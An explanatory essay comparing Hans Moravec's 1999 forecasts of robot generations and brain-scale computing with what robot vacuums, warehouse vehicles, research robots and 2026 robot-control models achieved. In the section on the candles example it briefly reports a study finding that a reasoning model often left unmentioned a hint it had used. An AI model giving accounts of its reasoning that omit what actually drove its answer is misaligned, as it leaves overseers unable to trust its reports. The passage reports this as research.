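# Hans Moravec's 1999 robot forecasts compared with what happened

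## What Moravec forecast in 1999, and the arithmetic behind it

The roboticist Hans Moravec joined Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and worked there on vision and navigation for mobile robots. For his doctorate in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying vehicle that took about five hours to travel 30 meters around obstacles.

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in December 1999, forecast that by 2040 a freely moving machine would have the intellectual abilities of a person. Moravec expected four generations of robots, beginning by 2010 with machines as big as people and about as clever as a lizard, and he estimated the computing power each generation would need. He measured it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a small step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. A robot would need 5,000 MIPS to match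 a lizard and 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second, to match a human. These figures come from the 1999 text. The version now online as Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* is a 2008 revision that gives 20,000 MIPS for the lizard.

Moravec knew he was forecasting in a field with a bad record. Experts in the 1950s had expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two. By his count, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide in 1999, most of them in factories, following wires under the floor, and the companies that made them were struggling or gone. He thought the mechanical bodies were already good enough but the computers were too weak.

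### Why Moravec counted instructions

This diagnosis rests on an observation now called Moravec's paradox, that computers often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, but have great difficulty with seeing and moving, which people do without effort. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers ran into it in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but their robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

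His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. He roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

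*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) attributes the failure of robotics to a lack of computation. By its account, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machine running a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and laboratories bought more, cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs' abilities seemed to grow with computing power. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, with 10 it could follow a gray patch in an image, with 100 a road, and with 1,000 it could build a coarse three-dimensional map.

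This is decent evidence that computing power had been holding back robot vision. It is weaker evidence about robots in general, because nearly every item on the list involves seeing or navigating and almost none involves using hands. Moravec also had no experiments above about 10,000 MIPS, so everything beyond that point rests on an estimate of what brains do.

### From the retina to the whole brain

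He got the estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its job well and because he had spent decades writing programs that did something similar. A thin sheet of circuitry in the retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, and each region reports about ten times a second. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. In the 1999 article the sum goes as follows:

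- 1 million regions × 10 detections a second = 10 million detections a second
- 10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,500 grams of brain ÷ 0.02 gram of retinal circuitry = 75,000
- 75,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million

The first two lines are engineering claims, and someone who disagreed could check them by writing a better program. The multiplication by 75,000 holds only if a gram of tissue from any part of the brain does about as much useful computing as a gram of retinal circuitry. In *Robots Among Us*, a June draft of the article, Moravec (1999) called this "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

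Moravec spelled out a second assumption in the 1998 paper. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. That is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. The figure therefore assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. To write such a program, a person or a learning process has to find out what the group accomplishes, and people knew this for the retina but not for most of the brain.

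The inputs are also less certain than the round result suggests. In the June draft Moravec wrote of "a few hundred" instructions per detection, and using 300 instead of 100 raises the estimate for the brain to 225 million MIPS. A disc of the size he described, two centimeters across and a tenth of a millimeter thick, weighs closer to 0.03 gram than 0.02, which gives about 50 million MIPS with the original 100 instructions. In the 1991 essay he had estimated only 10 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and later by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger than retinal ones.

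Moravec had one cross-check for his estimate, based on chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and counted the match against Deep Blue as support. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that fraction and one thirtieth is the value that makes the two numbers agree.

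If computers keep improving exponentially, even a large error in the retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power has a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings of computing power, which shifts the dates by a little over three years at one doubling a year, or by six or seven years at one doubling every two years. An error in the assumption that abilities arrive along with the computing power would change the dates far more.

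### Four generations of universal robot

Moravec forecast what he called "universal robots", mobile machines with arms. People could program them for almost any simple chore, as they can program a computer for any calculation. The MIPS figures and animals in the table come from the 1999 article.

| Generation | MIPS | Animal | What the robot could do | Period in the 1991 essay | Date in the 1999 article |
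|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | Lizard | Carry out chores from fixed programs; handle only the situations those programs cover | 2000–2010 | By 2010 |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Learn slowly on the job from reward and penalty signals | 2010–2020 | None |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in simulation, learn by imitation, explain its actions | 2020–2030 | None |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Reason abstractly and generalize | 2030–2040 | By 2040 |

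The 1991 essay illustrates the differences between generations with a kitchen example. A first-generation robot chopping beef hits its elbow on a cabinet, and keeps hitting it until the owner moves the work elsewhere or the manufacturer fixes the program. A second-generation robot's program holds alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right, and each alternative has a numerical weight that sets how strongly the robot prefers it. Separate routines detect trouble and success. A collision lowers the weights of whatever the robot has just done, and a job finished quickly raises them, so after enough collisions the robot switches hands. A third-generation robot has its collisions in a simulation of the kitchen and has a good chance of cooking properly the first time.

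Moravec expected the simulator to be the biggest job, taking thousands of programmers. It had to cover the objects in the house and also the people, including their beliefs and moods. A fourth-generation robot would then add a program that reasoned about the simulator's contents. In NOVA's October 1997 interview, *Hans Moravec*, he gave the example of spilled liquid. The monkey-level machine has to learn separately not to upend a glass, a jar and a pitcher, while the human-level machine works out the general rule. Reasoning comes last in this scheme although, by his own paradox, it is the easy part. He thought ordinary AI research would perfect it in the meantime, but that it would be of little use to a robot until the simulator could supply it with orderly facts.

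As the table shows, the 1999 article gives no dates for the two middle generations. The 1991 essay does, and Moravec seems to have held to them. *Progress in Robotics*, Case's (2000) review of Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, described the generations as arriving perhaps ten years apart. Moravec had told NOVA that the first would arrive around 2010 and the second around 2020, with each taking about a decade. So it is fair to hold him to mouse-level robots by about 2020 and monkey-level ones by about 2030. The 2010 date was the first to slip. The slides for Moravec's October 2000 talk, *Robots*, already put universal robots in 2020.

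Moravec was sure that human-level machines would outperform people in every area, intellectual or physical. He foresaw corporations with no human employees or investors, and thought robot scientists would have discovered most of what science knew in 2050. He predicted that robot intelligence would surpass human intelligence "well before 2050".

### How fast computers had to improve

Moravec estimated that the typical personal computer of 1999 was at least a million times less powerful than a human brain. Closing a millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is just over a million. He also reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. At one doubling a year, the gap would close in 2019, but in the published article Moravec wrote that at the present pace it would take "only about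 30 or 40 years". He had written 20 or 30 years in the June draft, and he returned to that estimate in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

Twenty doublings take thirty years at the pace of the 1980s and forty at the pace before that, so "at the present pace" is wrong for the longer figures. Moravec or an editor may have wanted a margin in case progress slowed, but the article contains no explanation.

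The schedule of robot generations requires even slower growth. To go from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040, computers have to become 20,000 times faster, which is 14.3 doublings in 30 years, or one about every 2.1 years. That is close to the rate in the 1991 essay, where Moravec assumed that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years. By 1999 he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and was reporting growth twice as fast, but the dates had not changed. He seems to have chosen a decade per generation as a reasonable round number rather than calculated it.

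The start of the schedule has even more slack. High-end desktop machines had reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999. If their speed doubled every year, they would pass 5,000 MIPS in 2002, eight years before the first universal robots were due, and reach 100 million MIPS around 2016. The dates could still hold if speed doubled only every two years. With yearly doubling, the robots would come years after the computers they needed, and those years would have to go to developing the software and an industry able to pay for it.

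### The products that were to come first

Moravec expected the industry to grow out of a series of products, each paying for the next:

1. A "navigation head" the size of a basketball, with several stereo cameras and mapping software, for fitting to existing industrial vehicles. A worker would teach it a route by leading the vehicle through once. The candidates were 10,000 driverless factory carts, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklift trucks.
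2. Small robot vacuum cleaners at about $1,000 that learn their way around a home, clean when needed, and return to a dock to recharge and empty their dust. In 1997 he had told NOVA to expect something like this within five to ten years.
3. Cleaning robots with arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, then larger utility robots that tidy, fetch, open doors and mow lawns.
4. Universal robots, "perhaps by 2010".

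His laboratory was working on the navigation head in a three-year project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its program divided the space around a robot into small cells and combined evidence from thousands of camera measurements on whether each cell was empty or occupied. With 1,000 MIPS, the program could process slightly more than one view a second, enough for slow travel indoors. Moravec compared this computing power to that of a guppy's brain. He thought it was enough for robots to work reliably in unfamiliar buildings, and he expected such robots in less than a decade.

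Moravec also judged reliability by what customers would accept. They had sent back earlier robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they forgave a breakdown after six months. A robot also had to be cheap, and its owner had to be able to set it to work without calling a specialist. These tests are better than the animal comparisons because one can check whether a product passes them.

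The third step, adding arms, is the weak point of the sequence. The navigation head and the vacuum cleaner both need to map their surroundings and avoid obstacles, which Moravec's laboratory knew how to do. Arms need dexterity. Moravec expected competition and investment to improve it once robots were selling, but he gave no estimate for it like the one he gave for vision.

### What would count as failure

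Moravec's basic assumption was that enough computing power eventually leads to human-level mental abilities. If this was false, he wrote, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that robots could not manage even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. Scientists would then have to find out what brains have and computers lack. He saw no evidence that computers lack anything of this kind, and argued that minds arise from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law.

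Someone could accept both of his points and still doubt the dates, because the points imply that a suitable program is possible, not that anyone will have written it by 2040. And if a robot with 100 million MIPS fails, that might only show that matching the brain takes more, so the claim, taken strictly, is hard to disprove. But Moravec also expected robots to match one animal after another as their computers grew more powerful, so his forecast can be checked long before 2040. A machine with 5,000 MIPS should be able to take out the garbage, and one with 100,000 MIPS should get better at it with practice.

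## 2000 to 2014: robot vacuum cleaners and warehouse vehicles, but no universal robot

Moravec expected mobile robots to succeed in industry before homes, because a business would pay $10,000 for a machine and a household perhaps $1,000. Instead, they succeeded in homes first. The American company iRobot began selling the Roomba, a small round robot vacuum cleaner, for $200 in September 2002, when Moravec's navigation head was still a laboratory project.

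### Vacuum cleaners

The Roomba could be cheap because it did without the mapping that Moravec thought essential. It spiraled over open floor, followed edges, backed away from drops and wriggled about when it got stuck. In his Encyclopædia Britannica article *robotics*, Moravec (2003) credited it with "a fraction of the wits of a beetle" but conceded that it covered a room reasonably well. iRobot's co-founder Rodney Brooks had argued since the mid-1980s that robots should react to their sensors through many simple behaviors instead of building a model of their surroundings. Moravec had spent two decades building such models, and the first big success in home robots came from the rival approach.

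The features Moravec had described arrived one at a time. Electrolux's Trilobite, sold in Sweden from 2001 for about $1,500, returned to its charger automatically, and Roombas did so from 2004. Kärcher's RC 3000 of 2003 also emptied its dust into its station. Neato's XV-11 of 2010 mapped rooms with a spinning laser and cost about $400. In 2018 iRobot combined these features in the Roomba i7+, which cost about $950. It remembered a map of the home, cleaned on a schedule, and recharged and emptied itself at a dock.

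Moravec got the machine right, and even the price, but he expected it too early. The five-to-ten-year forecast he had given NOVA ran out in 2007, and the slides for his October 2000 talk forecast a mass-market vacuum that mapped a home and emptied itself for 2010. He was also wrong about the sensor. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) gave the price of a scanning laser as $5,000 and expected it to fall only slowly, which was one of his reasons for preferring cameras and three-dimensional maps. Seven years later Neato was selling a complete vacuum cleaner with a laser for $400. The laser was cruder and had a shorter range, but a two-dimensional map is enough for cleaning a floor.

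The mass market he hoped for exists. According to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), manufacturers shipped 32.72 million home cleaning robots in 2025, of which nearly three-quarters, about 24 million, were vacuum cleaners. *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (박, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026 as 7.885 million robot vacuums worth $3.89 billion, or about $490 each. That is about half of Moravec's $1,000, even before adjusting for inflation. In December 2000 Moravec counted a hundred million potential customers. At the 2025 rate, the industry sells that many robot vacuums in about four years.

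Robot vacuum cleaners also caught on more slowly than the manufacturers hoped. Kärcher had expected robots to make up a third of home vacuum sales before 2010, but by then iRobot, the market leader, had sold only a little over 5 million home robots in eight years.

Moravec expected cleaning robots with arms to come next. Roborock began selling the first mass-produced vacuum with an arm, the Saros Z70, in 2025 for about $2,600. The arm can lift 300 grams, enough for a sock or a slipper, but it doesn't dust or scrub. Dreame showed a competing model the same year. Moravec had also expected larger, multipurpose robots to mow lawns, but manufacturers found it easier to build a separate machine for each chore. IDC now tracks robots for lawns, windows and swimming pools as well as floors.

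### Seegrid and the warehouse

Moravec set out to build the industrial product himself. In the Scientific American profile *You, Robot*, Walter (2005) described him as growing "very antsy" in the late 1990s because nobody else was making such a robot. The DARPA project took three and a half years, cost $970,000, and ended with a working demonstration. In February 2003, Moravec and Scott Friedman, a physician and entrepreneur, founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh to turn the demonstration into a product.

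Seegrid planned a light cart called the SG-100, which it expected to have on sale in about a year. A customer would push the cart through the building once, stopping to name important places, and could then send it to any of them. By late 2007 Seegrid had sold its first dozen robots, which were "tuggers", vehicles that pull loads around warehouses and factories. In his October 2000 talk, Moravec had expected a first product within three years and large industrial markets by 2005.

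In his 2008 revision of the Scientific American article, Moravec explained how a tugger learns a route. A worker leads it along the route once while its stereo cameras take about one view a second. In each view, the program picks out a few thousand distinctive patches and estimates each one's position in space. It merges the patches into a chain of three-dimensional grid maps, which describe a 30-meter "tunnel" around the route. When the tugger later drives the route alone, it compares the patches it sees with the stored maps to work out where it is. Poor light or a moved pallet can make a patch misleading, but a few errors matter little among thousands of patches. Seegrid used example routes to tune beforehand how the program weighs this evidence.

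The tuggers retraced routes that somebody had shown them, which was a good solution to the problem of buried guide wires. But Moravec had expected much more from the hardware. The tuggers ran on about 5,000 MIPS, the power he had assigned in 1999 to a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

By 2011 Seegrid had dozens of customers and 67 employees, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vision*. This was a tiny business compared with Moravec's hope of converting a million forklift trucks. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2014 during a dispute among its investors and emerged early the next year. It has since begun using lasers as well as cameras, and its range now includes lift trucks that pick up and put down pallets by themselves.

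The most successful warehouse robots worked in spaces adapted to them, whereas Moravec believed, according to Walter, that robots had to adapt to the world. Kiva Systems, which also started in 2003, stuck barcodes to the warehouse floor in a grid, kept people out of the area, and had simple robots carry whole shelves to workers at the edge. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million and announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of those machines descend from Kiva's design.

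### Moravec's three conditions

Moravec thought a commercial robot had to be reasonably priced, need no expert installation, and work for six months without a serious failure. Robot vacuums meet the first two requirements. Robot lawn mowers took longer to do so because older models need a wire around the edge of the lawn, a smaller version of the wires that guide vehicles in factories. Two-thirds of the mowers shipped in 2025 work without a wire, according to IDC, and shipments of wired mowers fell by about a tenth.

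Many industrial customers avoid the purchase price by renting. Kiva's success suggests that the rule against expert installation was too strict for the largest customers. Moravec had written that guide wires were worthwhile in large, exceptionally stable factories, and an Amazon warehouse is similar.

Reliability is harder to judge because manufacturers rarely publish failure rates. Moravec noted in 2008 that a Roomba could get trapped in clutter. Roombas still sold in the millions, even to owners who had to rescue one every week. His six-month rule came from experience with heavy machines that could roll over someone's foot. It probably matters much less for a light robot that its owner can pick up and move.

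### Counting mobile robots

Moravec found 10,000 mobile robots at work worldwide in 1999. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, now counts more than ten times that many sold in a single year. Its release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots. It puts the growth in transport robots at 21%, which implies sales of about 97,000 in 2024. A year earlier, the federation's *service robots see global growth boom* gave 102,900 for 2024, so the counts are accurate to within perhaps 5 or 10%.

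Moravec's own baseline is uncertain. In 2003 he wrote that industry had put about 100,000 self-guided vehicles to work, ten times the figure he gave in 1999. The August manuscript of his article shows that this was a total over five decades, with many of the vehicles presumably scrapped by then. Even if the larger figure is used, the industry now sells more mobile robots in a year than it did in its first fifty years.

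### What general-purpose robots could do around 2010

None of these machines was a universal robot, because each did one job. The closest in 2010 was the PR2, a wheeled robot about the size of a person, with two arms, cameras and a laser scanner. The Californian company Willow Garage built it for research laboratories and sold it for $400,000. Programmers could give it new tasks, as Moravec had imagined, and got it to open doors and plug itself into wall outlets.

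The PR2's best-known task was folding towels. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped a towel on a table in a random heap. The robot picked it up, turned it in front of its cameras, and used the geometry of the cloth to find a corner. It grasped that corner and repeated the search until it held the towel by two neighboring corners and could fold it on the table. It succeeded in all 50 trials, with towels it had not seen before, but took nearly 25 minutes per towel.

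The experiment partly supports Moravec. The arms were good enough, as he had said, and every attempt succeeded. But his plan for the first generation assumed that people could write a program for each chore and sell it like any other software. On the PR2, programming a single chore was a research project, and the result was far too slow to be useful in a laundry.

In June 2015, five years after Moravec's deadline, DARPA tested some of the world's best robots on simple physical work at the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. It had set up the competition after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, which left areas too dangerous for people to enter. Each of the 23 teams had an hour for its robot to complete eight tasks: drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three teams finished all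 eight. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Many other robots fell over, some while getting out of the car or opening the door.

The robots also had help from human operators, who directed them from a distance over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable so that the robots had to do some things alone. Moravec's lizard-level robot was supposed to work without an operator. The winner's design gave some support to his prediction, in the Britannica article, that wheeled robots would beat walking ones economically. KAIST's humanoid could kneel and roll on wheels in its legs, which made it much less likely to fall.

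The 2010 forecast failed. Moravec's examples of simple chores were vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. By 2010 some robots vacuumed homes and others, such as Aethon's TUG, delivered linen and medicine in hospitals. No robot on the market dusted or took out the garbage, so none could do all four chores. In September 2026 the federation still described most uses of humanoid robots as specialized and often dependent on teleoperation, or remote control by a person. On that evidence, the forecast was still unmet 16 years after its deadline.

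The delays varied. Seegrid's product came about four years after the date given in the October 2000 talk, and the complete robot vacuum about eight. Moravec had expected a vacuum with an arm before 2010, but it took at least 15 years longer and can barely tidy up socks. His forecasts were fairly good for navigation, his own subject, and much worse for manipulation.

### How Moravec revised the dates

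Moravec moved the date long before 2010 arrived. In the table, "about 30 years" and similar phrases appear as calendar years.

| Source | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, December 1999 | By 2010; 5,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 5 million MIPS | By 2040; 100 million MIPS |
| Talk, October 2000 | 2020 | No separate date | No separate date | By mid-century |
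| Britannica, July 2003 | Around 2020 | By about 2030 | By 2040 | Before mid-century |
| *Robots, After All*, October 2003 | "Perhaps by 2020"; 10,000 MIPS | About 2033; 300,000 MIPS | About 2043; 10 million MIPS | About 2053; 300 million MIPS |
| Scientific American, revised 2008 | By 2010; 20,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 5 million MIPS | By 2040; 100 million MIPS |
| *Watson and the future of AI*, January 2011 | None given | None given | None given | About 2041 |

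Moravec gave inconsistent dates for the first universal robots. In the October 2000 abstract he expected them "sometime after 2010", but an article he published two months later said "perhaps by 2010", probably because he had reused the 1999 text. In an undated interview about his book *Robot*, he told Roy Christopher to expect the first generation, and the beginnings of the second, by 2018. On his homepage he made a safer prediction, "mass-market utility robots before 2010", which the Roomba fulfilled.

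The October 2003 article alone gives several dates for human-level machines. Moravec wrote that computers would close the gap with the brain in another 20 or 30 years, which means 2023 to 2033. He also compared robots' progress with evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry, which gives 2038. This argument assumes that whatever took a long time to evolve is also hard to engineer, and its rate is based on a single comparison.

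Later in the same article, however, Moravec predicted the fourth generation within 50 years, or about 2053, while in a figure caption he still expected human-scale intelligence "before 2050". The August manuscript contains the 2020 date and the higher MIPS figures but not the periods of 30, 40 and 50 years, so he or an editor added those in the last weeks before publication. His figures for computing power are also inconsistent, since he estimated the brain at almost 100 million MIPS but gave the human-level robot 300 million.

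Scientific American continued to publish Moravec's 2010 date for universal robots after he had moved the first generation to 2020. It reprinted the original article in May 2004. For the 2008 version, he updated the information about computers and added Seegrid, but still predicted universal robots by 2010. He also raised his estimate of the computing power a robot would need to find its way in unfamiliar places, which he compared to a guppy's, from 1,000 MIPS to 10,000. In both 1999 and 2003, he had called robots that could do this "less than a decade away", but they did not appear when ordinary computers reached the original 1,000 MIPS.

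Moravec (2011), in *Watson and the future of AI*, wrote that even Seegrid's route-following was "barely possible" with the computers of the day. He still expected robots to see as well as people in about 30 years, and to be fully intelligent by then, because he thought the rest of AI was easier. That puts full intelligence at about 2041, one year later than his 1999 forecast, although the first generation of robots had slipped by at least a decade. He defended the new date by describing 2011 as the halfway point, after 30 years of research, and noting that exponential growth is much greater in the second half than in the first. This is true of computing power, but it applies to robots only if their skills also grow exponentially, and the slow progress with robot arms up to 2011 gave little sign of that.

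## 2015 to 2026: learning robots and reasoning software

In 2010, a research team had to write a program specifically for towels to get a robot to fold one. Over the next decade, many laboratories stopped programming movements by hand and began using neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training process sets from examples. Moravec had expected the first generation of robots to sell well with fixed programs and later robots to add learning. But fixed programs never produced a universal robot, and the people now trying to build one rely on learning from the start.

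### Vision-language-action models

In April 2022, Google researchers used a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, to break chores into steps. Their system, SayCan, could plan to clean up a spill by fetching a rag and going to the spill. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the model's general knowledge also ruled out using a placemat as the rag. But the model could not output movements, so other software had to control the robot as it picked up the rag, which turned out to be harder than planning the steps.

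Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model, which outputs the movements itself. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares it to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first handled a wide variety of tasks without separate training for each. It works as follows:

1. Developers start with a language model that can also process images, so it can already recognize a banana and interpret an instruction about one.
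2. People steer robots through many tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instructions and the movements. RT-2 learned from 130,000 of these demonstrations.
3. Training adjusts the model until it outputs the movement that the person made, as a series of numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper.
4. On the job, the model takes in the instruction and a fresh camera image and outputs the next movement. The robot makes it, and the cycle repeats.

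The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, too few for many tasks. Later models are faster partly because they output a short sequence of movements at a time.

Google DeepMind (2025) pairs its action model with a reasoning model, which plans the job, looks things up online, and sends the action model one step at a time in ordinary language. Many humanoid robots now have this two-part design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

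Moravec's first generation of robots needed someone to write a program for every chore. Learning from demonstrations avoids this problem. Demonstrations are easier to produce than programs, but developers need many of them, and a robot that has seen a chore thousands of times may still do it badly.

### Learning from reward and penalty

Moravec's second-generation robots learn from reward and penalty signals sent by "conditioning modules", but the robots choose only among alternatives that programmers have written in advance.

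Reinforcement learning keeps the signals but doesn't need the list of alternatives. The robot tries a movement, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google had seven robot arms practice picking objects out of bins, rewarding each attempt that ended with an object in the gripper. After about 580,000 attempts, the arms succeeded in 96% of grasps on unfamiliar objects. Reward learning on real robots therefore arrived slightly before Moravec's date of about 2020, but for a single skill and after far more practice than a household would tolerate.

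The American company Physical Intelligence reduced the practice needed by starting with a vision-language-action model that could already do the job roughly. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes the method. The robot works by itself while a person corrects some of its mistakes and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Training then uses these estimates to label movements as better or worse than expected. Afterwards, the robot runs with the model set to produce the better movements.

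On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The scoring closely resembles Moravec's, since the robot loses points for taking time and for failing.

Moravec's prewritten alternatives have done less well. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple task when it could only choose from ready-made movements, and in 90% of attempts at a harder task when it worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself. Conventional control software succeeded in 30% of attempts at the harder task. Although the test used one robot in fixed setups and its publisher, Toloka, sells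 AI training data, the gap is large.

Language models can also improve at a job without changing the network, by keeping a record of what they have tried. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulation test in which GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts. When the researchers removed its record of earlier attempts, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, the robot picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement, much as Moravec's first-generation robot keeps hitting its elbow in the kitchen.

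### Rehearsal in simulation

Moravec wanted third-generation robots to practice in a simulated copy of their surroundings before they touched anything. Developers now do something similar before they deliver a robot. They build a virtual room, have a virtual robot attempt a task thousands of times while the lighting and the positions of objects vary, and use the results to train the network that will control the real robot.

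Google DeepMind used this method for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it introduced on November 10 as its most capable vision-language-action model (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon turns images of a real scene into a realistic virtual copy and generates thousands of practice runs in it. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is trained on these runs and on real demonstrations. Argon also examines videos of failed attempts, suggests causes, and tests fixes in simulation and on real robots. The new model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's in relative terms, but these figures don't separate the effect of simulation from the effects of Google's other changes.

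World models, which are learned simulators, come closer to what Moravec had in mind because the robot can use one while it works. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict how video continues. They then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the results of a robot's movements. To do a task, the program compares the current camera image with a picture of the goal. It predicts the outcomes of hundreds of possible movements, refines the most promising ones, has the robot carry out the best one, and starts again with a new image. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds.

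Moravec expected programmers to write the simulator, including what things are for and where they belong. Most of this did not have to be written by hand, because language models learned much about purposes and people from text. They still fall short on the physical part. In the RoboColiseum test, a model recognized a cooking pot but had the robot grasp it awkwardly. After the researchers added an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands.

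### The candles on the table

In Moravec's example, someone asks a third-generation robot why there are candles on the table. The robot might consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and reply that it put the candles there because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner.

A robot with a current language model and a record of its owner's preferences could easily give this answer. Google DeepMind's 2025 robot model writes out its reasoning before it acts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a July 2026 system whose reasoning model talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes. Moravec expected this kind of conversation around 2030, so this part of his forecast arrived early.

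It is less clear that the answer would be true. In Moravec's design, the simulation that produced the explanation had also chosen the action. A language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions. They found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A plan the robot wrote before fetching the candles would be better evidence than an explanation it gave afterwards. Neither would explain the individual arm movements, because a separate network chooses those.

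### Factories and homes in late 2026

The best-known factory result of late 2026 comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the assembly line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled its arms and hands while a reasoning model tracked its progress through the task. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

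The test was a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. If the 96% refers to single brackets and the robot handles one a minute, it would fail more than twice an hour. A dropped bracket is a minor failure, but someone has to pick it up, and Moravec's customers wanted six months without a serious problem.

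In November 2025 Figure, another American humanoid company, reported a longer trial. It said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of running. Like the Mercedes robot, they did one job at one station, as ordinary industrial robots have done for decades.

Household tests cover more tasks, and their results are much less even. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models' control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

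GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models can handle some precise physical work, such as the cart task, but they seem to have more trouble picking up loose or soft objects and getting them into an awkward space.

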